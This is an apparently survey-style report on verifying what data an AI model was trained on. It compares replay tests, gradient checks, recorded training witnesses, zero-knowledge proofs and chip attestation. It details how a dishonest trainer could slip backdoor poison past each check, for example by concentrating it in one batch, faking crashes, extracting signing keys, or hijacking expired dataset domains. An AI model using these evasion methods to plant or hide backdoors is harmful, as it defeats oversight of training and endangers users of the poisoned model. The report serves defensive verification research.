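The jumps also show whether the Trainer skipped documents that it listed. The Verifier finds the level below which 10% of the validation set's jumps fall. Skipped documents have jumps similar to those of validation documents, so about 10% of them fall below this level, but few of the documents that the model trained on do. If 6% of a segment's listed documents fall below the level, the Trainer skipped at most 60% of the segment. If the Trainer skipped nothing, this upper bound is close to zero.

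The Verifier then chooses to replay the segments that failed a test, those in which the weights moved unusually far or the validation loss jumped, and a few at random. The random ones matter because a Trainer who added data to every segment would make the weights move farther in all of them, so no single segment would stand out.

With a 1% sample, these tests take only about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The Verifier computes the loss for the segment's documents at two checkpoints, for a random set of training documents, and for a set of validation documents. That makes four loss computations for each 1% sampled, each taking about a third as much computation as training on the same text (4 × 1% / 3 ≈ 1.3%). This figure excludes replay, which would add another 0.2% per replayed segment in the example run, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

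### The experiments on GPT-2

Choi and colleagues tried the protocol on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments.

To imitate undeclared data, the researchers added to one training segment either web text equal to 50% of the segment's data or computer code equal to 5%. The memorisation test could not detect the additions, because the Verifier can only test documents it knows about, and the model had trained on all of those. However, the weights moved further than usual in that segment, and a replay ended further from the saved checkpoint than honest replays did from one another. Replay also detected an addition of 1/32 to the data in one training segment of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

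The experiments imitated skipped data by leaving out 5%, 50% or 95% of the listed documents. With a 1% sample and 20 random seeds, the test consistently separated honest segments from those with even 5% missing. It gave no useful upper limit on how much the Trainer skipped for the smallest Pythia model, but it worked for those with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Memorisation is clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for larger runs, but weaker near the end of training, when the steps are smaller. Because the test gives only an upper limit, a high figure is a reason to replay the segment but doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

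They also joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, which would hide any data that the second run used before the join. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of data from the earlier segments. A Trainer can smooth out the jump by inserting averages of the two checkpoints on either side. In another experiment, such averages failed the memorisation test because training had not produced them.

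These alterations were all much larger than those that matter for poisoning. The smallest GPT-2 addition was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. In the example run, a segment of 1,000 steps holds 4 billion tokens, and 250 documents make up 0.0125% of it. If the Trainer replaces other data with these documents instead of adding them, the weights also move about as far as they should. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that adding some data while removing other data hides the unusual movement. The Verifier would then have to notice that 0.0125% of the segment was missing, or happen to replay that segment and find a difference larger than the hardware noise. This is why they exclude small additions and backdoors from what the protocol can detect. They also warn that a Trainer might secretly lower the learning rate for a while so that a larger change leaves less trace.

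If data arrives in large sets, the Trainer can compute a new seed for each set before training on it. In the example run, this would cover the fine-tuning examples but not the reinforcement-learning stage. In that stage, the Trainer has nothing to hash beforehand and could tailor the responses to weights it already knows.

### Replays that match exactly

If two machines could produce identical weights, the Verifier could compare hashes and would need no tolerance. A 2024 method called optimistic verifiable training makes the weights identical by controlling the rounding. The Trainer computes with more digits than it keeps, then rounds. Two machines whose results differ only in the last digits will usually round to the same number, but 0.12499 rounds to 0.12 and 0.12501 rounds to 0.13. When a value lies this close to a boundary, the Trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor's machine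 rounds the same way.

The method is optimistic because the Trainer's result stands unless an auditor who has repeated the run disputes it. The two sides then compare hashes of their weights from halfway through the run. If the hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. They keep halving the stretch until they find the first step on which they differ. For the 500,000 steps of the example run, this takes 19 comparisons, and a referee has to recompute only one step to decide who is right. Settling a dispute therefore takes little computation, but the auditor must first repeat the whole training run. The auditor would almost certainly notice even a single swapped document, because the weights would no longer match after that step.

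The rounding records also take up space. *OVIG*, which proposes a competing scheme, puts the verification overhead of this approach at 4.75 times that of its own scheme, and the storage and transmission at about 1,150 times. The comparison is unfavourable to exact replay because it uses a job that trains only one layer of a language model, while exact replay still has to record the rounding throughout the model.

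### Comparing gradients and demanding a deposit

*OVIG* tolerates hardware noise but measures it more carefully. It is for model owners who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The scheme compares gradients, the lists of numbers that training uses to adjust the weights. Before the job starts, the owner or a calibration service trains briefly on several kinds of GPU (ten in the experiments) and measures how much the gradients from honest training differ. The provider then trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals, and publishes a Merkle root over the saved states. A public random number selects the intervals to check only after the root is published. A committee replays each selected interval, computes the gradient at its own endpoint and at the provider's, and rejects the interval if the differences exceed the calibrated range.

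Comparing gradients is a better way to detect cheating than comparing weights, because the training program may scale down or clip large updates, which also shrinks the effect of cheating on the weights. The committee compares whole distributions of differences rather than one overall distance, because a large change in a few places can have little effect on the overall distance.

In the tests, the check wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps, before the accepted range was tripled for actual use. It caught every altered interval that the committee replayed, including ones where the provider had changed a single token of the input to Qwen3-4B. A provider who deviated as far as the check allowed could not change any of its 100 target answers, compared with 86% when nobody checked and 86% under a memorisation test modelled on the one by Choi and colleagues. Their full protocol also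 includes replay, so the memorisation result covers only part of it.

The perfect detection rate applies only to intervals that the committee opens. One of the settings that *OVIG* recommends divides a run of one million steps into 500 intervals, of which the committee opens 25. If a provider alters one interval, there is a 95% chance that the committee will not open it. Checking adds 14.3% to the computation.

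The scheme relies on a deposit to make up for this. At this setting the provider must put down about $493, and loses it if an interval fails. This may deter a contractor who wants to save on computing costs, but a backdoor can be worth far more. Under the scheme's formula, with a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of wrongly punishing an honest provider, the deposit must rise by about $21 for every dollar the cheat is worth to the provider. An intelligence service might not care about the money. The scheme also assumes that most of the committee is honest. Its cost figures come from fine-tuning about 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters.

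### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses*, which Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, moves the replay onto the Trainer's own machine and carries it out during training. The aim is to let researchers prove what data their models saw, so that others can trust published comparisons without repeating them. A program called the prover runs next to the training program. It writes a signed record for every step and immediately replays a random selection of steps, 1% in the experiments. The Verifier later checks the records without doing any training. Simplified, a record looks like this:

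```
record of step i
  before      sketch of the weights, hash of the optimiser state
  data        hash of the batch, fingerprints of its passages
  after       sketch of the weights, hash of the optimiser state
  draw        random number computed from the lines above
  replay      result, if the draw selected this step
  link        hash of the previous record, signature
```

The prover computes the draw only after the Trainer has committed to the outcome of the step, so the Trainer can't behave honestly on just the steps that will be replayed. For every step, the Verifier also checks that the record's "after" line matches the "before" line of the next record, so an extra, unrecorded step between them would break the match. The remaining way to cheat is inside a recorded step, for example by training on a different batch from the one listed.

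Hardware noise is much less of a problem because the same machine repeats the step with the same compiled program. The prover also records that program's hash and size. Without a record of the size, a Trainer could hide a whole dataset in the code. The passage fingerprints can be used to check whether a given text was in the recorded batches, but, as with other absence proofs, the check only finds exact matches.

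The sketch is a shortened version of the weights that is fast enough to compute at every step. The prover multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix, which leaves far fewer numbers, and hashes those. Suppose a row has only two weights, a and b, and its sketch is 0.6a + 0.8b. Changing only one weight always changes the sketch, so a dishonest prover has to change both to keep it the same, for instance by raising a by 0.4 and lowering b by 0.3. In general, if the sketch keeps m numbers for each row, a change that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least m + 1 weights in that row. The replay can then look for such a change by comparing one randomly chosen weight.

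Liu and Sharma prove a completeness theorem and a soundness theorem. An honest Trainer always passes, because the same inputs give the same sketches and hashes. A Trainer with k invalid steps passes with a probability of at most εᵏ, where ε is the largest chance that one invalid step escapes. With p for the share of steps that the prover replays, the value of ε depends on what the Trainer changed:

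- If the optimiser state differs from what it should be, a replay finds the difference, because the prover compares the whole state. The step escapes only if there is no replay, so ε is 1 − p. Training on other data normally falls under this case, since common optimisers keep running averages of past gradients.
- If only the weights differ, in a way that the sketch misses, the replay depends on the one weight that it compares. The bound is then 1 − p(m + 1)/N, where N is the number of weights in the model.

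The second value is far weaker. Suppose the example run's 7 billion weights are split into rows of 4,096, and the sketch keeps 1% of each row, or 41 numbers. At p = 1%, the guaranteed chance of catching one altered step is about 6 in 100 billion, and for 250 altered steps it is about 15 in a billion. The general theorem uses this weaker value because it must cover every kind of cheat, so it guarantees almost nothing for a large model.

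Exploiting this gap would require deliberately editing the weights without changing the sketch. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million parameters, searching for edits that changed its output on chosen sequences while preserving its normal behaviour and the sketch. The sketch detected every edited model they report. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one kind of search on a small model.

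The system's overhead is low. Liu and Sharma tested it on models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters, including models split across two GPUs. With the system, training the 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. In separate tests, they substituted, added or left out training sequences. They report that replaying at a rate of 1% is almost certain to detect any changes large enough to count as meaningful poisoning, including additions, which the statistical tests by Choi and colleagues can't detect reliably.

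### What the guarantee assumes about the prover

The Trainer owns the machine on which the prover runs and may control everything else on it. In the fast version of the system, only obfuscation protects the prover's signing key. Obfuscation scrambles a program so thoroughly that its owner can't work out what is inside. Liu and Sharma assume that the Trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, copy out its code or modify it unnoticed. A Trainer who extracted the key could sign records for replays that never happened, whatever the replay rate.

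They tested this by giving the package to an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 and telling it to produce a valid but false record. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They say this was not a full security audit, and an AI company or an intelligence service could spend months on the problem. Parts of the prover also share a Python environment with the Trainer's code, and they call their protection "best-effort". The proofs assume a stronger arrangement, in which a cryptographic proof shows that the prover ran correctly.

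The theorem also assumes only one attempt per run. The Verifier registers each run before it starts and treats an aborted run as rejected, since a Trainer could otherwise start again whenever a replay exposed cheating. Runs that last for weeks sometimes crash, so a practical system would need a rule for restarting from a checkpoint. A careless rule would let the Trainer fake a crash each time the prover selected an altered step.

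Another gap is that Liu and Sharma, to allow for fine-tuning, make no claim about what the initial weights contain. They assume that the Verifier, who has access to those weights, would notice a large amount of undeclared information in them. But the Verifier can't tell which text a model was trained on by inspecting its 7 billion weights, so every step could be valid even if the run started from a model with a backdoor.

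### How many altered steps a random replay catches

Suppose the prover replays each step independently with probability p, and a replay always exposes an altered step. The chance of catching a Trainer with k altered steps then follows the same formula as the chance of finding poisoned documents in a random sample:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Altered steps | Chance of detection when replaying 1% of steps | Replay rate needed for a 95% chance |
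|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 3% |
| 250 | 91.9% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.3% |

The chance of detection depends on the number of altered steps, not on the total length of the run or the number of poisoned documents. If the Trainer in the example run scatters 250 swapped documents at random over 500,000 steps, nearly all of them will be in different steps, and the chance of detection is about 91.9%. But a batch holds 2,000 documents, so the Trainer can put all 250 in one step, where they make up an eighth of the batch and the chance of detection is 1%. With 25 documents in each of ten steps, the chance is 9.6%.

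Liu and Sharma distributed their alterations uniformly, so their finding of near-certain detection applies only to a Trainer who spreads the altered data over many steps. Poison concentrated in a few steps might not work as well. Souly and colleagues placed their documents at random positions, so their result doesn't show that 250 documents in a single batch would plant a backdoor. A dishonest Trainer could test this by experiment, and could place the documents near the end of the run, where less clean text would follow. Concentrating the poison is even easier in fine-tuning, because the poison is a larger share of a much shorter run.

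A prescribed order doesn't prevent this, because an insider who knows the seed can look up which documents will share a batch and replace those. The loader that hashes every batch is the better defence for an honest company that wants to catch an insider, since it checks all the steps and needs very little computation. Sampling matters most to an outside Verifier who can't trust the loader.

Measurements from Nguyen and colleagues support this kind of calculation. Their Verifier replays a fixed number of randomly chosen segments, ten in the tests. If the Trainer made up 10% of the run, the chance that all ten draws miss the false part is at most about 35%. In the experiments, between 31% and 49% of such runs passed, depending on the type of network. For the image classifier, 22 of 45 passed, and in 21 of those no draw had landed on a false segment, so the comparison rarely missed a false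 segment that was drawn. A Trainer who altered only one segment would have had a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught.

A Trainer who could discard failed runs could keep trying until one escaped detection. By the formula, a run with 250 altered steps and a 1% replay rate escapes about 8% of the time, so success would take about 12 attempts on average. Liu and Sharma give a figure of 100 full training runs, but at that replay rate, that is right only for about 460 altered steps. With one altered step, the first attempt would usually succeed.

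Even a small chance of detection may deter a company that would lose its customers if caught. A spy with a stolen password has less to lose, and a 1% risk is unlikely to stop anyone who badly wants a backdoor. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered step, the Verifier needs 95% of the run replayed, which takes almost as much computation as the original training. The alternative is a proof that covers every step and that the Verifier can check without repeating the training.

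## Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware as a link from data to weights

A Verifier who replays 1% of the steps in the example run has a 1% chance of catching a single altered step. A proof of training would cover all 500,000 steps, and the Verifier could check it in less than a second. The Trainer does the extra work of producing the proof along with the weights. The proof is a file that the Trainer could not feasibly have produced if its claim were false. Special hardware can also attest to every step, with far less overhead, but then the Verifier has to trust the chip.

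### What a proof of training establishes

The proof shows that running this program on the data under this root, from these initial weights, gives these final weights. The Verifier needs the proof to be succinct, meaning that it is short and takes far less work to check than the training took. The Trainer usually also wants it to be zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing except that this claim is true, which keeps the documents and weights secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that people often call any succinct proof "zero-knowledge", although the two properties are separate.

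Suppose the Trainer inserts a batch of 250 undeclared documents between steps 300,000 and 300,001. As with the records in Training Witnesses, the weights after one step have to match the weights before the next, and the extra batch breaks this match. If the Trainer leaves the extra batch out of the run it proves, the proof applies to a different set of final weights. Either way, the poisoned weights have no valid proof. A valid proof therefore rules out undeclared data inside the proven run, which a Merkle root alone does not.

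The statement covers only that run. The proof is still valid if the initial weights came from a model with a backdoor, or if the program contains poisoned sentences. It also does not check the description of the data, so it would not detect the altered encyclopaedia article or a dataset that the Trainer had engineered to pass an audit.

The company might also serve its customers a different model from the one its proof covers. Anyone who can download the weights can hash them and compare the result with the proven model's hash. A customer who only receives answers over the internet would need a separate proof for each answer. According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang), the fastest existing system, zkLLM, takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

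One party could check the proof on behalf of many others. In *PoT*, Sun and Zhang (2023) describe a scheme in which a government agency checks the proof of training once and endorses the commitments to the model and the data. An author who asks about a particular work then needs only a short proof that the work is or isn't in the endorsed data. They tested these short proofs on a set of 50,000 small images and got no wrong answers, but they report no test of the proof of training itself.

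### From a training step to a proof

The Trainer first commits to the data, the initial weights and the program. It then has to express every update as a list of equations, called constraints. Take a model with a single weight, w = 3, and one training example with the input x = 2 and the correct answer y = 7. The model predicts 6, which is 1 too low. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent raises the weight to 3.2. Written as constraints between whole numbers, the step looks like this:

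```
prediction   p = w · x               6 = 3 · 2
error        e = p − y              −1 = 6 − 7
gradient     g = e · x              −2 = −1 · 2
new weight   10 · w' = 10 · w − g   32 = 30 + 2
```

The last line multiplies everything by 10 to avoid a fraction. If someone had changed the answer to 9 before training, the new weight would have been 3.6. With the committed answer of 7, no values of p, e and g give that weight. Other constraints check the inclusion proof of each training example, so the Trainer can use only data under the published root.

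Next, the Trainer proves that all the constraints of a step hold. Roughly, the proof system encodes the numbers in the calculation as a polynomial, and a false number anywhere gives a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses arithmetic with about 2^255 possible points, so a comparison at one random point would miss the difference less than once in 10^70 tries. Replaying random steps is not as reliable, because one altered step leaves all the others valid.

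Finally, the Trainer folds the proofs together in pairs. Checking two proofs is a computation, so the Trainer can prove that it checked them correctly and that the first step's final weights are the second step's initial weights. The new proof replaces the two old ones. After 19 rounds of folding, the example run's 500,000 proofs, one for each step, would become a single proof.

The choice of hash function greatly affects how much computation a proof takes. SHA-256 is fast on ordinary computers but awkward to express as constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that inclusion proofs inside a proof of training would take about 100 times as much computation with SHA-256 as with Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs. A developer who expects to need such proofs might therefore build a second tree over the same data with Poseidon, but would then have to prove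 that the two trees hold the same documents.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, has the same difficulty. In its example, a bank suspects that a company trained a model on stolen customer records. The protocol proves that the training was correct and checks each training record against the bank's list, without showing the records to the auditor. But the two checks use different commitments, and Sharma assumes that both hold the same data. If that assumption fails, the company could have trained on one dataset and submitted another for comparison. Sharma tested the protocol on linear and logistic regression with up to 23 inputs per record. Proving a step took up to about 3 seconds and produced a proof of about 80 kilobytes.

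### Why floating-point arithmetic and scale make proofs expensive

Proof systems work with exact whole numbers, while GPUs round after nearly every operation. A Trainer can change the training to use numbers with a fixed number of digits after the point, which can be stored as whole numbers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* does this, but it makes the arithmetic slightly less accurate. Alternatively, the Trainer can write the rounding rules as constraints. A proof system can split 6.5 into a sign, an exponent and a fraction (+1.625 × 2²) and check each part as a whole number. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 constraints for one multiplication and addition.

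Rounding also rules out a shortcut for checking the multiplication of large matrices, which makes up most of the work in training. To check that A times B equals C without repeating the multiplication, a Verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes over 1,000 times less work. But the two sides add the numbers in a different order, so with floating-point numbers they round differently, and even a correctly computed C fails the check.

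The example run needs 8.4 × 10^22 operations, or 4.2 × 10^22 multiplication-addition pairs. At 90 constraints per pair, that is about 4 × 10^24 constraints. If a GPU could prove a million constraints a second, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, proving the whole run would take about 120 billion GPU-years. Specialised methods for exact arithmetic take far less time, but still much longer than training.

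Early research therefore dealt with small models. Garg and colleagues published experiments with proofs of training in 2023. Around the same time, zkDL proved training steps for image networks with tens of millions of parameters, and Kaizen followed in 2024 with proofs for deep networks. VeriLoRA later handled a language model with 13 billion parameters by covering only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that proving a single step takes about 250 seconds on an A100 GPU.

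### Proving a fine-tuning run

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, from October 2025, also uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. A setting called the rank determines how thin these matrices are. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers. The proof therefore has far fewer updates to cover, but it must still cover the computation that passes the text through the frozen weights.

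On a server with up to four GPUs, proving one step with sequences of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Doubling the sequence length raised the rank 8 time to 40 seconds. Folding 10,000 step proofs took 8.7 minutes. The final proof was 4.1 or 5.7 megabytes, depending on the proof system, and checking it on a laptop took under 0.2 seconds. The switch to whole-number arithmetic raised the model's perplexity by 2–3%. Fine-tuning the example model on a million examples, at 64 per step, would take 15,625 steps. At 16.8 seconds per step, the Trainer could prove them all in about three days.

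*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* doesn't name its base model or give its size, so the three-day estimate may not apply to a model with 7 billion parameters. Its worked example gives a few million constraints for a step through one attention block. For a batch of 64 sequences, or about 131,000 tokens, that is a few dozen constraints per token. Even one block of a mid-sized language model computes thousands of numbers per token, so the count is hard to believe unless the example uses a much smaller batch.

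The stated tolerance is a more serious problem. Because the proof approximates some functions, it accepts each new weight within a margin of the calculated value. The published formula and default settings give a margin of at least 0.003. The optimiser, AdamW, typically changes a weight by about the learning rate, which for LoRA is often around 0.0001 or 0.0002. If the formula is taken literally, the margin is larger than the whole update, so a Trainer could swap the batch and still pass. In the reported tests, proofs failed when the researchers altered the learning rate or another optimiser setting. But the proof compares those settings directly with the declared ones, so the tests don't show that the margin is safe.

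### A design for proving pretraining

In their June 2026 proposal, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a design different from existing systems would add only about 2–10% overhead to training. They were answering two sceptical judgements, which they accept for existing systems. Shavit judged in 2023 that zero-knowledge proofs could not efficiently cover long series of updates to billion-parameter models. Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000 and reveal the model's architecture. At that rate, the example run would need about 1.3 million chip-years on the chips that Shavit assumed, compared with 972 chip-days for the training itself.

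Before the run, the Trainer publishes one hash that covers a specification of the training, a Merkle root of the dataset and a Merkle root of the initial weights. The specification lists every operation, the number format, the order of additions, the random seeds and the rule for choosing batches. The Verifier sees only the specification's hash, so the architecture stays secret. As a first test, the Verifier picks random documents from the dataset, and the Trainer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.

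During the run, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, that makes 756 Merkle roots per step. The Trainer links the roots in a chain so that it can't revise them later. These commitments cover the intermediate steps of the calculation, while a series of checkpoints records only its results.

A dishonest Trainer could still invent a consistent record of a run that never took place, while the real training happened elsewhere. Large runs spread the model over many machines, which exchange numbers at every step. To prevent such a forgery, the Verifier installs a device on the cables between the machines to hash this traffic, and the Trainer later has to show that the recorded results would have produced it. A weaker version uses a network card that runs signed software. Neither version records traffic between GPUs inside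 one machine, so a fine-tuning job small enough for a single machine would leave no trace in the hashes.

Once the chain is final, the Verifier reveals a secret random number that it committed to before the run. This number determines which steps, layers and individual results to check. The Trainer recomputes the selected steps on its GPUs and passes the intermediate results to a proof program, which checks them against the published roots and verifies the floating-point arithmetic.

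Even within a selected step, the program checks only a sample of the results. One of Llama's matrix multiplications on 2,048 tokens produces about 34 million results, and proving all of them would take 1,024 GPUs about 14 hours at the assumed speed. Proving 4,605 random ones takes about seven seconds. If at least 1% of the results are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most about 10^-20. Sampling within a step is adequate for finding a swapped batch, because the swap changes nearly all the step's results and the batch's text doesn't match the dataset's root.

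Most of the system doesn't exist yet:

| Part | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training that gives identical results every time | Measured for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs: 1.6% slower with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 8.2% slower with 8,192 |
| Hashing intermediate results | Estimated to slow an optimised system by 0.5–1.5% |
| Proving one full step of Llama 3.1 405B | Estimated at 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, or about $14,000 |
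| Network device | Not built at the required speed |
| Proving the backward pass (the calculation of gradients) for a full language model in native floating point | Never demonstrated |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the backward pass the riskiest of their thirteen open problems, because a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. They forecast a working system within about 36 months, by mid-2029, but this depends on simultaneous progress on several of these problems. The seven-hour estimate also treats 2,048 tokens as a full step, while one step of the example run processes 4 million.

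The low cost comes mainly from leaving most of the run unproved. If only one of the 500,000 steps in the example run was altered, a Verifier who picks 1,000 steps has a 0.2% chance of picking it. With 250 altered steps, the chance of picking at least one is about 39%. Proving 1,000 full steps of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $14 million by the same estimates. The proposal calls the result "detection-grade". It offers a stronger version of random replay, in which an outsider witnesses the run and the Trainer's data and architecture stay secret, but it doesn't refute the view that proving every step of a large run is impractical.

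The design is much better suited to finding large deviations than small ones, such as a company exceeding a legal limit on training compute. If a Trainer uses twice as much data as it declared, seven random checks of the input have a 99% chance of revealing this. For the same chance of finding 250 extra documents among the example run's billion, about 18 million checks would be needed.

Exact matching creates a problem for honest Trainers too. Chips occasionally make silent errors, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 of them in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A check might reject an honest step because of such an error, and a dishonest Trainer could pass off a deliberate change as one, since there is no reliable test yet to tell the two apart.

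The basic protocol doesn't prove that the initial weights were random, and it leaves out reinforcement learning. An extension to reinforcement learning could commit to the random seeds for the model's responses and prove that the model generated those responses. Tasks scored by a fixed program, such as a test of computer code, would be the easiest to include. If another neural network gives the scores, the Trainer would also need to prove how that network was trained.

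### Chips that sign what they ran

Hardware attestation replaces the mathematical proof with a signature. The chip contains a secret key and a certificate from its manufacturer. When a program starts in a protected area of the chip, called an enclave, the hardware hashes the program's code. This hash is known as a measurement. The program can then report the hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the chip signs the whole statement. For the example run, it might contain:

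```
program     hash of the data loader and training code
inputs      root of the 1 billion documents
            hash of the initial weights
output      hash of the final weights
signature   made with the chip's key
```

A signed statement from the chip would give an outside Verifier evidence that the Trainer used the loader that rejects unlisted batches, and that the loader checked batches against the published root. The statement could cover every training step without any step being repeated. But a measurement only identifies the code. If the approved program has a bug that lets it fetch data from elsewhere, the chip will still correctly sign that the approved program ran. The Verifier therefore has to examine the code and check that the statement covers every input.

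Attestation adds little to the running time in the published tests, but those tests don't show how much time it would add on large GPU clusters. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, running the sampler and the software that prepares the proofs in an enclave on an ordinary processor added 3–6% to the training time, but the GPU calculations took place outside the enclave. The tests of Atlas also lacked full GPU attestation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that NVIDIA's current protected mode has neither the interface nor the speed to hash all the traffic between the GPUs in a machine.

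They also object to relying on a handful of chip companies, particularly for international agreements, where governments may not trust a foreign supplier. They estimate that chips built specifically for verification would take another six to ten years to design, certify and install. Until then, a Verifier has to trust that the manufacturer kept its master keys safe, that the chip's built-in software has no serious flaws, and that the owner can't extract the key.

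The last of these is the hardest to justify when the Trainer owns the machines. Much of this technology exists to protect a cloud customer's data from other customers, who can't touch the hardware. A dishonest Trainer has the servers in its own building and can work on them for months. In 2025, academic teams published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to recover keys used for attestation. With such a key, a Trainer could sign a statement about a run that never happened, and the statement would look the same as a genuine one.

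A stolen key would therefore undermine all 500,000 steps. Manufacturers can withdraw a key after they learn of the theft, but a Trainer has good reason to hide it. Stronger protection would have to be physical, such as inspections, seals that show tampering, or a data centre run by somebody else. Attestation is still useful to an honest company that worries about its own staff, because an insider with a stolen password usually can't open a server and attach equipment to it.

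### Replay, proofs and attestation compared

The table uses the most developed example of each method. The last column is for the case where the Trainer in the example run swapped the documents in one of the 500,000 steps.

| Method | What the Verifier has to assume | Cost | Largest run shown | One altered step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replay, as in Training Witnesses | The Trainer can't extract the replay program's key or predict which steps it will replay | Up to 19% more training time when replaying 1% of steps | A model with 2 billion parameters | 1% chance of detection |
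| Proof of every step, as in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | The proof system and its software are sound, and the numerical tolerance is small enough | 17–31 seconds per step | LoRA fine-tuning of a model of unstated size | The proof fails if the change exceeds the tolerance |
| Proofs of sampled steps, as proposed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | As above, and the Trainer can't tamper with the network device | Estimated at 2–10% of the training cost, plus more for denser sampling | None, since nobody has built the full system | 0.2% chance of selection if the Verifier samples 1,000 steps |
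| Hardware attestation | The chip's maker is trustworthy, and the Trainer can't extract the key | 3–6% for an enclave that excludes the GPU calculations | Small fine-tuning jobs, without full GPU attestation | An attested loader stops the run, but a Trainer with the key can hide the change |

No one has demonstrated a method that would reliably expose one altered step to an outside Verifier in pretraining at the scale of the example run. Attestation comes closest in coverage and overhead, and replay can reduce the reliance on the chip. If the Verifier replays random steps on its own machines, it can catch a Trainer with a stolen key when an altered step is among those replayed. This helps most against changes spread over many steps.

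## Whether recorded data is what it claims to be, and whether it is safe

Suppose that in the example run the Trainer is honest, the lineage record lists everything that reached the weights, and a proof covers all 500,000 steps. Suppose also that 250 of the billion documents are forum posts that an outsider wrote to plant a backdoor. The crawler's operator collected them in good faith, the Trainer hashed them correctly, and the model trained on them as declared. Every check described so far passes, because the record accurately lists the training data, including the poisoned posts.

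To catch this, someone has to check where the documents came from and what they contain. Hashes help a little with checking origin and hardly at all with judging content.

### Dates, signatures and licences

A commitment makes later changes to a document detectable, but it doesn't show where the document came from. An independent time stamp shows only that the document existed by the stamped date. This can rule out some authors, since a page stamped in 2015 can't be the output of a model built in 2025. A page stamped in 2026 could have been written by a person or a machine, and could be much older than its stamp.

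A signature shows that whoever held the signing key released the document. If the supplier altered the encyclopaedia article before signing it, the supplier's signature would still be valid. A signature by the encyclopaedia's publisher would expose the alteration, but only if the Trainer had the page exactly as the publisher signed it. Training pipelines usually strip out menus and formatting, so the Trainer would have to keep the signed original and record how it extracted the text. Even then, the publisher's signature would be valid on an article that a vandal had edited before the publisher signed it.

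A signature also doesn't show that the signer had the right to license the text. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit datasets, found licensing and attribution problems across widely used collections of training data. Licence information was often missing or ambiguous, which makes it hard for developers to comply with the terms. If a dataset has no clear licence, the Trainer should record the licence as unknown and keep a copy of the page that offered the data, so that a reviewer can investigate later.

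### When the content behind an address changes

Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that the image a user downloads may not be the one the dataset's maintainers saw. When a domain name expires, a new owner can serve a different image at the old address while the caption in the dataset stays the same.

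The team examined ten popular datasets and estimated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each for less than $60 a year, at July 2023 domain prices. One dataset, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already expired. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought several expired domains from each and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of attempts.

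Maintainers can prevent this attack by hashing each image when they collect it and publishing the hashes. The download program then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. Six datasets adopted this method after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. The hash must cover the image itself. LAION-5B already came with hashes, but they covered the address and the caption, so they still matched after somebody replaced the image. Two older datasets had image hashes, but almost none of the download programs checked them.

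The check also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners often resize or compress images, which changes the hash. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more of the images, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to match it. A Trainer who stores the files when collecting them and trains on the stored copies avoids the problem, and storing text takes little space.

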